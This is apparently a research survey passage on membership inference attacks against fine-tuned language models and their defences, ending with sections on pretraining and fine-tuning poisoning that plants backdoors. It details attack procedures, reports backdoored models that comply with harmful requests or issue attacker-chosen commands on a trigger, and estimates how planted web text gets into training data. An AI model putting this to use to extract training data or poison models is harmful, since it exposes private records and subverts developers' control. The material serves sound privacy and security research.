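However, the leakage does not require a public base model. Zhang and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-7B as their reference, which is neither the base model of Llama-3.2-3B nor closely related to it in training. Their loss test used no reference model, and its score on arXiv papers still rose from 0.508 to 0.822 after fine-tuning.

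### Model size and type of text

Larger models usually leak more after full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found a clear upward trend in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues found one in OPT models from 125 million to 6.7 billion. Ran and colleagues, who used LoRA, found that leakage increased up to about one billion parameters and then declined. To keep the number of trained parameters roughly constant, they had lowered the LoRA rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, as the models grew. The increase in the other studies may therefore depend partly on the number of trained parameters, and not only on the model's total size.

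The type of text matters because some non-members look almost exactly like members. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on finance instructions, documents about companies' climate policies, and database commands, and found the database commands hardest to classify. The non-members that the test wrongly flagged had the same structure as members and differed only in details such as a table name or a number. A model that has learned that structure predicts both well. Zhang and colleagues likewise found lower AUCs on a set of mathematics problems than on their other sources.

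The type of text also affects how many members a test catches at a strict threshold. Ilić and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on PubMed abstracts and on emails from the energy company Enron. Their attack had an AUC of 0.952 on the abstracts and 0.886 on the emails, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught 46.4% of the training abstracts and only 3.3% of the training emails. Some emails outside the training set must have scored very high, perhaps because they repeated material from emails inside it.

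### The gap between training and validation loss

To check progress, developers routinely compare a model's loss on its training data with its loss on held-out validation data. A widening gap means the model is fitting particular training texts better than similar new ones. Yeom and colleagues linked this gap to membership inference in theory.

Moreno Ribas (2026), in a master's thesis at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, measured the correlation between the loss gap and attack effectiveness in language models. The 375 evaluations covered five attacks, five fine-tuning methods and models of 1, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, with measurements over five passes. The correlation ranged from 0.838 to 0.996, depending on the attack. A word-count control showed no obvious difference between members and non-members. Attacks that used the base model as a reference became effective at smaller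 gaps than attacks that did not.

Part of this correlation follows from how the two are measured, because the loss test works only to the extent that members have lower loss than non-members, and the gap is the average size of that difference. The result is still useful because a developer can track the gap during training without running an attack. Moreno Ribas suggests using the gap as a practical warning sign.

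A model with a small gap can still be vulnerable, however. After Ran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on chatbot conversations, the gap was only 0.007 nats per token, yet their best attack reached an AUC of 0.721. The validation conversations were probably easier to predict even before fine-tuning. When the team fine-tuned with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit memorisation, their attacks fell to about chance and the gap became negative, between −0.034 and −0.054. If that is roughly the gap without memorisation, a model with a gap near zero may have memorised a considerable amount. A developer could correct for this by measuring the gap on the base model first and subtracting it.

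### Full fine-tuning against LoRA

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so one might expect it to memorise less. Ilić and colleagues compared it with full fine-tuning on 10,000 XSum texts, using the same attack throughout:

| Model | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: members caught at 1% false positives | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
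| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.993 | 82.6% | 0.553 | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 0.998 | 98.6% | 0.835 | 7.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.999 | 99.0% | 0.840 | 17.6% |

For GPT-2, LoRA reduced the share caught by a factor of 55, almost to the 1% expected from random flagging. The factor was 13 for GPT-2-XL and 6 for Llama-2. Ilić and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning method matters more than the size of the model.

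Their other results weaken this conclusion. On AG News, a collection of short news items, the attack identified 46.7% of members in a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 but only 39.4% in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, so any protection from LoRA was smaller than the effect of other differences between the two models. A developer who used LoRA on short news items would have had much less protection than the XSum results suggest.

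### Whether the two methods learned equally well

A model that learns little from its fine-tuning data also leaks little about it, so comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA is fair only if both produce models of similar quality. Ilić and colleagues list the same learning rate and number of passes (three) for their full and LoRA runs, but they do not report how well the resulting models performed. LoRA often needs more training to reach the same quality, so Zhang and colleagues gave it five passes instead of three on Pythia. The LoRA-tuned GPT-2 may have resisted the attack partly because it had learned very little.

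Zhu and colleagues provide a better-matched comparison on the climate policy documents. Full fine-tuning raised Llama-7B's accuracy from 49.3% to 67.7%, and LoRA raised it to 67.4%. The reference test had an AUC of 0.882 after full fine-tuning and 0.735 after LoRA. T5-Large reached 64.3% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 64.4% with LoRA, and the test's AUCs were 0.853 and 0.724, respectively. LoRA therefore leaked less even when the models were about equally accurate. However, two models with the same accuracy can differ in how well they predict the text itself.

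Amit and colleagues similarly found that LoRA significantly reduced the risk for their text classifiers and barely affected accuracy. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that LoRA causes a significant loss of quality, but in another that it offers a favourable balance between quality and privacy. In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B, the average AUC over ten tests was 0.819 after full fine-tuning and 0.641 after LoRA. But the reference test still reached 0.918 on web pages after LoRA, close to its 0.949 after full fine-tuning.

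The evidence indicates that LoRA reduces leakage at equal accuracy, but not that the reduction is generally 55-fold. That figure comes from one small model, one dataset and a comparison that did not control for quality.

### What LoRA-Leak found

Earlier research had suggested that LoRA protected fine-tuning data from membership inference. Ran and colleagues argued that those studies had used weak attacks and overlooked the base model as a source of information. They used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2-XL, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B on news classification, chatbot conversations and medical exam questions, with 8,000 to 10,000 examples per task. They then ran fifteen attacks on 512 members and 512 non-members.

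The main results come from models trained for three passes, when the validation loss was still relatively low. The best attack on Llama-2 had an AUC of 0.765 on news, 0.721 on conversations and 0.775 on medical questions. A version of Min-K%++, which refines Min-K% by adjusting for the model's uncertainty at each position, did best in all three cases. Using the base model as a reference raised its AUC on medical questions from 0.689 to 0.775. GPT-2-XL leaked less, with a best AUC of 0.603 on news.

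These figures show that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning leaves detectable evidence. However, Ran and colleagues measured their attacks by AUC, which does not indicate how many individual texts an investigator could identify with few false alarms.

The choice of layers also made a large difference. Ran and colleagues kept the number of trained parameters in Llama-2 roughly constant and varied which layers received the LoRA matrices. On news, the best AUC ranged from 0.585 to 0.765. Leakage was highest when they included the layers that expand the model's internal representation inside each block. Knowing that a developer "used LoRA" is therefore of little use in judging the risk without also knowing the rank, the layers and the number of passes.

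### A clinical model that leaked little

Membership inference does not always work well against models fine-tuned on private data. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' health records. Its developers had fine-tuned it on de-identified hospital data. The study used 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from Llemr's training data and 10,000 from its evaluation data.

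The loss test had an AUC of 0.539 and caught 1.46% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The best version of Min-K%++ did only slightly better, with an AUC of 0.549. Paraphrasing the questions and answers before testing them left the AUC almost unchanged at 0.540. If the model had memorised exact wording, paraphrasing should have weakened the result. The small signal may instead come from remembered facts, or from a difference between the two sets of questions.

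The AUC of 0.539 is surprisingly low given the loss gap. Average loss was 1.962 on members and 2.216 on non-members, a difference of 0.254. In the LoRA-Leak experiments, Llama-2 had a gap of only 0.059 on news, yet the loss test had a higher AUC, 0.648. Individual losses must have varied widely in the clinical data. If the losses of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.254 and an AUC of 0.539 would imply a standard deviation of about 1.8, seven times the gap. Loss gaps are therefore hard to compare between models and datasets, even if they track leakage closely within one set of experiments.

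Nemecek and colleagues describe their study as work in progress. They had the model from before clinical fine-tuning but did not report a test that used it as a reference. This could matter because, on medical exam questions, the loss test in LoRA-Leak had an AUC of 0.600, while the best attack with a reference reached 0.775. The clinical result shows that simple tests can fail on a fine-tuned model, but a stronger test might still detect which records Llemr was trained on.

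## Two 2026 attacks on fine-tuned models, token by token

Most membership tests reduce a text to a single number, such as its average loss. Two attacks published in 2026 examine each token separately, and they often identify several times as many members at low false-positive rates. Ilić and colleagues at JetBrains Research call theirs EZ-MIA, where EZ stands for "error zone". *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced window-based comparison, or WBC. Both attacks use the base model as the reference and require no training by the attacker. Each text is run only once through the fine-tuned model and once through the base model.

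### EZ-MIA: counting only the wrong guesses

EZ-MIA scores a text in four steps:

1. Run the text through the fine-tuned model and the base model, and record the log-probability that each gives to every token.
2. Keep only the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's most probable token is not the one that actually comes next.
3. At each error position, subtract the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's.
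4. Add up all the increases, add up all the decreases without their minus signs, and divide the first total by the second.

The following example uses an invented text, "Forty nervous geese boarded the ferry", and treats each word as one token.

| Actual token | Base model: probability | Fine-tuned model: probability | Fine-tuned model's top guess | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
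| Forty | 0.0005 | 0.001 | The | +0.69 |
| nervous | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | years | +1.39 |
| geese | 0.01 | 0.008 | people | −0.22 |
| boarded | 0.002 | 0.004 | were | +0.69 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.84 | the | left out |
| ferry | 0.04 | 0.03 | train | −0.29 |

The increases add up to 2.77 and the decreases to 0.51, so the score is 2.77 / 0.51, or about 5.4. The attacker flags the text as a member if the score is above a chosen threshold.

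Correct guesses are left out because training on a text has its largest direct effect on the tokens that the model predicts badly, even if it still predicts them badly afterwards. Each training step raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus the token's current probability. That factor is 0.2 for "the", which already has a probability of 0.80, and almost 1 for "nervous". A non-member's probabilities change only because the model trained on other texts.

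Ilić and colleagues checked this by counting how often fine-tuning raised the correct token's rank among the model's possible next tokens. In GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, this happened at 69% of error positions in members and 52% in non-members. At positions where the model guessed correctly, the figures were 32% and 28%. In a smaller test on GPT-2-XL, the score had an AUC of 0.895 when they computed it from error positions and 0.797 from correct guesses.

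Dividing one total by the other adjusts for log-probabilities changing more in some texts than in others. They swing widely in a text full of rare words, whether or not the model trained on it. If every change in the table were twice as large, both totals would double and the score would still be 5.4.

However, the ratio is unstable in short texts. If the probability of "ferry" had stayed at 0.04 instead of falling to 0.03, the score would have been 12.4 instead of 5.4. Ilić and colleagues found this weakness in tests on XSum news articles of varying length, where the non-members that the attack wrongly flagged averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members. The members that the attack missed were longer than average, and the fine-tuned model often predicted them worse than the base model did.

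### How much EZ-MIA gains

The main comparison is with SPV-MIA, the strongest earlier attack tested. SPV-MIA prompts the fine-tuned model to generate text and trains a reference model on that text. It then compares how the two models' probabilities change when the candidate text is slightly reworded. Besides training the reference model, this takes about 42 runs through a model for each candidate.

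On GPT-2 fully fine-tuned on WikiText, EZ-MIA identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 17.5% for SPV-MIA. At a 0.1% rate, the figures were 14.0% and 1.8%. If 5% of the candidates were members, 78% of EZ-MIA's flags at the 1% threshold would be correct, compared with 48% for SPV-MIA. The results at the 0.1% rate are less certain because only ten of the 10,000 non-members determined the threshold.

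EZ-MIA's advantage varied across tests. On WikiText with a LoRA-tuned Llama-2, SPV-MIA had a slightly higher AUC than EZ-MIA (0.780 against 0.771), but EZ-MIA identified more members at a 1% false-positive rate (9.4% against 5.4%). On the Enron emails with the DeepSeek model, EZ-MIA identified only 3.3% of members, close to the plain loss test's 2.9%.

The main experiments also favored the attack in one respect, because Ilić and colleagues scored exactly the 128-token sequences on which the model had trained. A document's owner who does not know how the developer divided it into sequences would score tokens preceded by somewhat different text.

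### Ten million tokens

Chen and colleagues first studied where members and non-members differ. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B for three passes on 10,000 synthetic lessons based on Khan Academy course outlines. They then measured how much fine-tuning had lowered the loss on each token in those lessons and in 10,000 held-out ones, about 10 million tokens in total at 512 per lesson.

The average drop was 0.393 nats per token for members and 0.331 for non-members. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what such lessons are like, which helped on both groups. Most tokens changed very little, and a few changed a lot. About 1.8% of member tokens were more than three standard deviations from the average, compared with the 0.3% expected from a bell curve.

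The largest drops in loss were almost equally common in members and non-members. Chen and colleagues attribute them to terms that recur throughout the fine-tuning data. A model fine-tuned on thousands of lessons becomes much better at predicting the vocabulary of lessons, even in a lesson it wasn't trained on, so a large drop on a token is weak evidence that the document was a member.

Members and non-members differed most clearly in the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicted worse than the base model did. Raising the probability of common terms lowers the probability of other tokens. In members, training on the text itself partly offset these losses, so the decreases were slightly smaller than in non-members.

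### WBC: many small votes

An average handles such data badly, because a few very large changes can outweigh hundreds of small ones. WBC limits their influence by turning the text into a series of votes:

1. Take a short window, for example the first three tokens, and add up the loss of each model over it.
2. Count one vote for membership if the fine-tuned model's total is lower than the base model's. The size of the difference does not matter.
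3. Slide the window forward by one token and repeat until the end of the text.
4. Calculate the share of windows that voted for membership.
5. Repeat the procedure with other window sizes, and average the shares.

Chen and colleagues use ten window sizes, from 2 to 40 tokens, with most of them at the small end. For the sentence about the geese, now including the +0.05 change for "the", windows of two tokens give four votes out of five, and windows of three give four out of four. With just these two sizes, the score would be (0.8 + 1) / 2 = 0.9.

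Now suppose the fine-tuning data was mostly about waterfowl, and the probability of "geese" rose from 0.01 to 0.55. Even if the model had never been trained on this sentence, the average change per token would nearly triple, from 0.39 to 1.09, while the WBC score would remain 0.9.

A window of one token would be too noisy, since a token's loss can rise or fall for many reasons. With long windows, one extreme token can decide the vote of every window that contains it. On the Khan Academy lessons, using only four-token windows gave an AUC of 0.834, while using only 32-token windows gave 0.702. Using all ten window sizes gave 0.837, so most of the benefit comes from short windows rather than from combining sizes. When Chen and colleagues kept the windows but replaced the votes with the magnitude of the differences, the AUC fell to 0.705.

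An investigator still needs known non-members to set a threshold, because a score above one half doesn't by itself indicate membership. The paper's mathematical model assumes that a non-member's windows split evenly, but fine-tuning also lowered the average loss on non-members.

### Results on eleven datasets

Chen and colleagues tested WBC on Pythia-2.8B with six synthetic and five real datasets, and compared it with thirteen other methods. They report an average AUC of 0.839, against 0.754 for the best competitor. At a 1% false-positive rate, WBC identified an average of 14.6% of members, against 5.2% for the best competitor. Their per-dataset results for WBC average 0.844 and 13.0%, so the reported averages are slightly off, but WBC's lead is large either way.

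The share of members caught ranged from about 20% on synthetic texts modelled on web pages to 2.8% on WikiText. An older method that combines several scores caught slightly more on WikiText at that threshold, 3.5%, despite a much lower AUC.

WBC caught a larger share of members when the texts were longer and when the model was larger. When the researchers cut the Khan Academy lessons from 512 tokens to 64, the share fell from 13.5% to 1.9%, since a short text has few windows. On the same lessons, WBC caught 46.7% of members in Llama-3.2-3B and 56.6% in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J.

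On GPT-2, WBC had an AUC of 0.505, about the same as guessing. Chen and colleagues suggest that small models memorise little of such complex material. But EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.95 or more on all three datasets that Ilić and colleagues used to fine-tune GPT-2, so model size can't be the whole explanation. Ilić and colleagues used different texts from Chen and colleagues, and twice the learning rate. Neither group ran the other's attack, and these results don't show which attack is stronger.

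### Where the two attacks agree

Both papers locate the evidence in tokens that fine-tuning did not teach the model to predict well. EZ-MIA drops every token that the fine-tuned model guesses correctly, which probably removes many of the domain terms that Chen and colleagues found uninformative. In the waterfowl example, EZ-MIA would leave out "geese" because, at a probability of 0.55, it would be the model's top guess.

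The two sets of tokens are not identical. An error position is one where the top guess is wrong, even if fine-tuning greatly raised the correct token's probability, as it did for "nervous". Chen and colleagues found the clearest difference among tokens whose probability had fallen. EZ-MIA also uses these tokens, since smaller decreases shrink the denominator and raise the score.

In both papers, the direction of a change is also more informative than its size. Ilić and colleagues tried six ways of combining the changes at error positions in GPT-2-XL. Averaging the changes gave the lowest AUC, 0.877. Counting the share of positions where the probability had risen gave the highest, 0.904, slightly above the 0.895 of their own ratio. That count is close to what WBC does with a window of one token.

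Neither attack depends on the model having memorised whole passages. Chen and colleagues found the extreme changes scattered through each text almost at random. This fits the earlier finding that a membership test can succeed on a text the model would never reproduce verbatim.

### What an attacker needs

Both attacks need the log-probability of every token in a text that the attacker supplies. For EZ-MIA, the attacker also needs to know whether each token was the model's top prediction. Anyone who can download the fine-tuned model can compute these values, and a customer can get them from a service that runs the model and exposes them. Chen and colleagues point out that vLLM, a common program for serving models, has a setting that returns log-probabilities for prompt tokens.

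Commercial services differ in whether they return token log-probabilities. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, from December 2025, names Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok as services that do. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, treat OpenAI's models as giving text only, while noting that some returned limited probabilities for their output. The attacks need log-probabilities for a fixed text that the model might never generate. Log-probabilities for the model's own output are not enough, so an investigator has to check which kind each service returns.

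The second requirement is a reference model, ideally the actual base model, though a related model can serve. Against Pythia-2.8B, WBC's AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.774 when Chen and colleagues used the smaller Pythia-1.4B as the reference, and to 0.769 with the larger Pythia-6.9B. With GPT-J, which comes from a different family, it fell to 0.673, slightly below the 0.685 from simply comparing average losses. Chen and colleagues suspect that the local comparisons were disturbed because the two models split text into tokens differently.

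In-context probing needs no reference model. The attacker measures the log-probability of a candidate text alone and then with a related passage in front of it. The passage works somewhat like one more step of fine-tuning. It usually raises the log-probability of a non-member more than that of a member, because training has already made most of the possible improvement on the member. The passage can be a similar public text or an altered version of the candidate itself. On a set of medical conversations, this attack had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.837 for Min-K%. The attack still needs log-probabilities from the fine-tuned model.

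### Testing with text alone

The attack by Hallinan and colleagues works when a service returns only text, without word probabilities. It gives the model the opening of a document and asks for the rest many times. It then measures how much of the true continuation appears in each attempt as matching runs of words, and combines the scores, for example by taking the highest. More attempts tend to improve the result.

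On WikiMIA, the attack had an AUC of 0.64 against one version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method that asks the model to pick the original passage out of a set of paraphrases. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge WikiMIA's mismatch in dates, which may inflate even the 0.64. They also found newer models, such as GPT-4o, more resistant to the attack.

These figures concern pre-training data, so they are not directly comparable with the results of EZ-MIA and WBC. More fundamentally, the method can detect only text that the model partly reproduces, while EZ-MIA and WBC rely mostly on tokens that the model would not choose to write. Withholding log-probabilities is therefore a simple and probably effective protection for a company that keeps its model's weights private, but it doesn't help if the weights are published.

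A service could also flatten the probabilities with temperature scaling. Mild flattening lowered WBC's AUC only from 0.837 to 0.821. Stronger flattening lowered it to 0.763 but made the model's output repetitive and incoherent.

### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's influence on every update and adding random noise. The strength of the guarantee depends on ε (epsilon) and a very small allowance, δ (delta). A smaller ε means more privacy. Including a record in the training data can raise the probability of any outcome to at most *e*^ε times what it would be without that record, plus δ.

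This gives a limit on every membership test. Take "the test flags this record" as the outcome. Its probability is the true-positive rate if the record is a member and the false-positive rate if it is not, so

true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a 1% false-positive rate, no attack can identify more than about 2.7% of members. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit far above 100%, so it does not constrain attacks, and any protection at that level has to be shown by experiment.

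Chen and colleagues ran such experiments with WBC on the Khan Academy lessons. The table also includes their results for LoRA and for SOFT, a defence that rewrites part of the training data. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

| Training of Pythia-2.8B | WBC: AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | not given | not given | 4.77 |
| Full fine-tuning, no defence | 0.837 | 14.6% | 3.49 |
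| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 0.751 | 7.8% | 3.85 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 0.674 | 4.2% | 4.68 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 0.561 | 1.9% | 4.77 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.748 | 7.4% | 3.77 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.578 | 1.8% | 3.93 |
| SOFT | 0.494 | 1.2% | 3.48 |

At ε = 1, the attack caught 1.9% of members, within the theoretical limit. Chen and colleagues describe the loss of quality as modest, but the model's perplexity was the same as before fine-tuning, so it leaked almost nothing because it had barely learned from the data. At ε = 8, the model kept about 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and WBC still caught half as many members as it did without a defence. The researchers set the noise by dividing 1.1 by ε, but the true relationship is not that simple, so the labels 4 and 8 are best read as noise levels rather than privacy guarantees.

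Zhang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on arXiv papers using LoRA with differential privacy. At ε = 1, perplexity fell only from 13.19 to 12.86. At ε = 100, it fell to 11.66, but their combined attack had an AUC of 0.735. The method also required 67% more computation at ε = 1.

### SOFT: paraphrasing the most exposed texts

Zhang and colleagues designed SOFT to change only the examples most at risk. The developer first trains on the whole dataset for one pass. Before each later pass, SOFT finds the training texts whose loss has fallen below the average loss on validation data. A language model then paraphrases part of each text, by default the second half, and training continues on the altered version. The fine-tuned model can still learn the content but is trained on the exact wording less often.

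In Llama-3.2-3B fine-tuned on arXiv papers, SOFT lowered the average AUC of ten tests from 0.766 to 0.527. The strongest test, which uses a reference model for comparison, identified 2.1% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, down from 89.2%. On web pages, it still identified 9.3%. Perplexity on the arXiv papers was 12.26 before fine-tuning, 9.78 after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.49 with SOFT, so the model kept about 70% of the improvement. On Llama-3.2-1B, SOFT required 16% more computation.

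Another drawback for confidential data is that the main experiments used commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude to write the paraphrases. A company that cannot send its records to an outside service would have to use its own model. Zhang and colleagues tried BART, a small open model, and describe the protection as comparable. The AUCs were similar, but with BART the reference test caught 14.5% of members instead of 2.1%.

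SOFT also works less well against an attacker who knows about it. When the attacker paraphrased the candidate texts with the same model before testing them, the share caught by the combined attack rose from 3.3% to 14.9%. Without any defence the same attack caught 25.8%, so paraphrasing reversed more than half of SOFT's reduction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SOFT withstands such attacks, and the AUC remained low, at 0.595. An attacker could also score only the first half of each text, which SOFT leaves unchanged by default.

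### Whether the defences stop the new attacks

Only WBC has been tested against these defences. SOFT did best, reducing the attack to guessing without worsening perplexity. This result calls for caution because the test used one dataset and one model, and several researchers worked on both SOFT and WBC. WBC was also not tested on paraphrased candidates, which had previously been the more successful approach against SOFT.

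The result is also surprisingly strong. SOFT paraphrased half of each text in the 30% with the lowest loss and left the other 70% unchanged. If WBC had become useless on the altered texts and worked as well as before on the rest, its AUC would have been about 0.74. Its AUC was 0.494, so WBC could no longer detect the unaltered texts either, and the paper does not explain why. A replication by another group would be valuable.

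Ilić and colleagues tested EZ-MIA against LoRA but not against differential privacy or SOFT. The missing test matters little for differential privacy with a small ε, because the mathematical limit applies to every possible attack. SOFT has no such limit, so the evidence that it protects training data comes only from the attacks researchers have tried, which do not yet include EZ-MIA.

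## Planting 250 documents and checking whether they were learned

Someone who plants documents wants to know whether they were in the training data and whether the model learned from them. Whether it learned depends partly on how many documents they planted. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number needed for a simple backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The paper's team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

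### A fixed number of documents

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and trained separate models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, which gave 72 models.

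The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. To measure success, the researchers had the model continue 300 ordinary passages, each with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is high for random text, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

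With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. In charts published by Anthropic, it was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others. With 100 documents, no model learned the backdoor. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Of the numbers of poisoned documents tested, 250 was the smallest that worked, but the true minimum for this backdoor may be well below that. In the two largest models, the effect began to appear after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents.

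### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model trained to follow instructions, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor's success.

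They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. However, the number needed depended strongly on the learning rate. In a dataset of 1,000, it rose from 20 at the highest learning rate to 90 at the lowest. The number is therefore "near-constant" only when the training settings stay the same.

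### What later clean training removed

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors by very different amounts. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training a poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the success rate of a language-switching backdoor declined slowly. In the Llama experiment, they fine-tuned on all the poisoned examples first, and the 100,000 clean examples that followed reduced the success rate almost to zero.

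They also simulated safety training by teaching models that had the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, and for Pythia the rate fell almost to zero. But these examples directly opposed the unwanted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what a backdoor does may never train against it.

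Two papers from 2026 tested which effects of poisoning remain after developers turn a base model into an assistant or agent. Their findings on the effect of model size conflict.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one of two rival companies. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, this rate rose by 19.0 percentage points in a base model with 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning on clean data, only 2.6 points of the increase remained. The effect faded less in the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, which kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points.

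Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. Again, 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. From the smallest model to the largest, the final success rate rose from 13.1% to 92.7% for the more effective of two triggers, and from 2.1% to 10.5% for the other.

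The difference may come from the behaviours themselves. Training on ordinary chat data can weaken a model's lopsided opinion about two companies, but that data never mentions the trigger, so it rarely contradicts a rule about it. No experiment has tested both behaviours in the same models.

Hu and colleagues also tested small numbers of documents. In five runs with 250 documents, the finished agents never issued the command. With 2,500 documents, the largest model issued it on 1.4% of prompts for one trigger, in a single run. The main experiments used roughly half a million documents. The original result for 250 documents therefore does not apply to every behaviour, as Anthropic had cautioned when it published that result.

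### Getting into the training data

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, which an outsider can't do. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was already getting their text included, rather than producing enough documents.

Graf and colleagues estimated this difficulty for text added to public comment sections. They simulated the process on stored copies of web pages and posted nothing on live sites. Comments appeared on 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the simulated comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed an open set of filters from AI2. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is the product:

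0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, someone would have to attempt to plant text on about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. The estimate comes from one public crawl and one set of filters, and a commercial developer's process could be stricter or looser.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. The documents in the 250-document study would probably not survive this rewriting, but a false claim might survive in different words.

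### Checking the behaviour

The direct way to test whether a model learned a backdoor is to compare its behaviour on the same prompts with the trigger, without it, and with similar phrases that nobody planted.

The test includes similar phrases because any strange phrase may confuse a model. If the trigger produces the behaviour and similar phrases don't, the model probably learned it from training on that particular phrase. In one of the poisoned Llama models, Souly and colleagues found that the model complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger, about 7% of those containing a similar phrase, and none of those containing neither. Hu and colleagues had an even better control, because they also trained otherwise identical models without the poison, and these never issued the command. An outsider rarely has such a model and must rely on similar phrases.

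A negative result is hard to interpret. In the original study, models trained on all 100 poisoned documents still behaved normally. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the weaker trigger produced the command in only 1.8% of individual attempts.

The result also depends on when someone tests the model. For that same trigger, the success rate was 0.4% right after pre-training and 13.1% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. A developer who tested only the base model could easily have concluded that it had not been poisoned.

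### Testing the planted texts for membership

Membership inference can detect that a model trained on the planted texts even if its behaviour has not changed.

Planted texts should be easier to detect than ordinary documents. A planter usually posts many similar texts, so the model trains on their shared parts repeatedly, and repetition greatly improved detection in the OLMo 2 experiment. Unusual wording also helps, because the rest of the training data does little to make it predictable. McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani (2025) found in *Stealth by Conformity* that membership was easier to infer for backdoored samples than for ordinary ones in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data.

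This advantage applies only to the planted texts. Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?* that a backdoor did not separate the losses of clean members from those of clean non-members. Planting a backdoor would therefore not help someone find out whether a model had trained on another person's documents.

A planter can also hold back a random share of the texts, as with canaries, to get matched non-members and calculate a false-alarm rate. It's less clear how well membership inference would work on the documents from the 250-document study. They shared a trigger, but the gibberish after it differed in each, so most of each document appeared only once. Souly and colleagues measured the models' behaviour, not whether a membership test could identify the documents. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes the access such tests require as impractical.

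### How both checks can mislead

Filtering can make a collection-level test fail even when some documents got through. If only a tenth of the planted texts reach the training data, their average effect falls to about a tenth. The number of pairs needed grows with the square of that reduction, so the 13 pairs in the OLMo 2 experiment would become more than 1,200, and someone who planted 250 texts would probably detect no effect. If the texts are rewritten before training, the model may learn a planted claim without training on its exact wording, so a membership test on the original text could be negative even though the planting worked.

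The two checks can give different results after later training. In OLMo 2, most of the effect on log-probability survived post-training, but clean instruction tuning removed most of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' models. A membership test might therefore still detect documents whose effect on behaviour has nearly disappeared. These results come from different models and kinds of text, so the idea still needs a direct test on one poisoned model.

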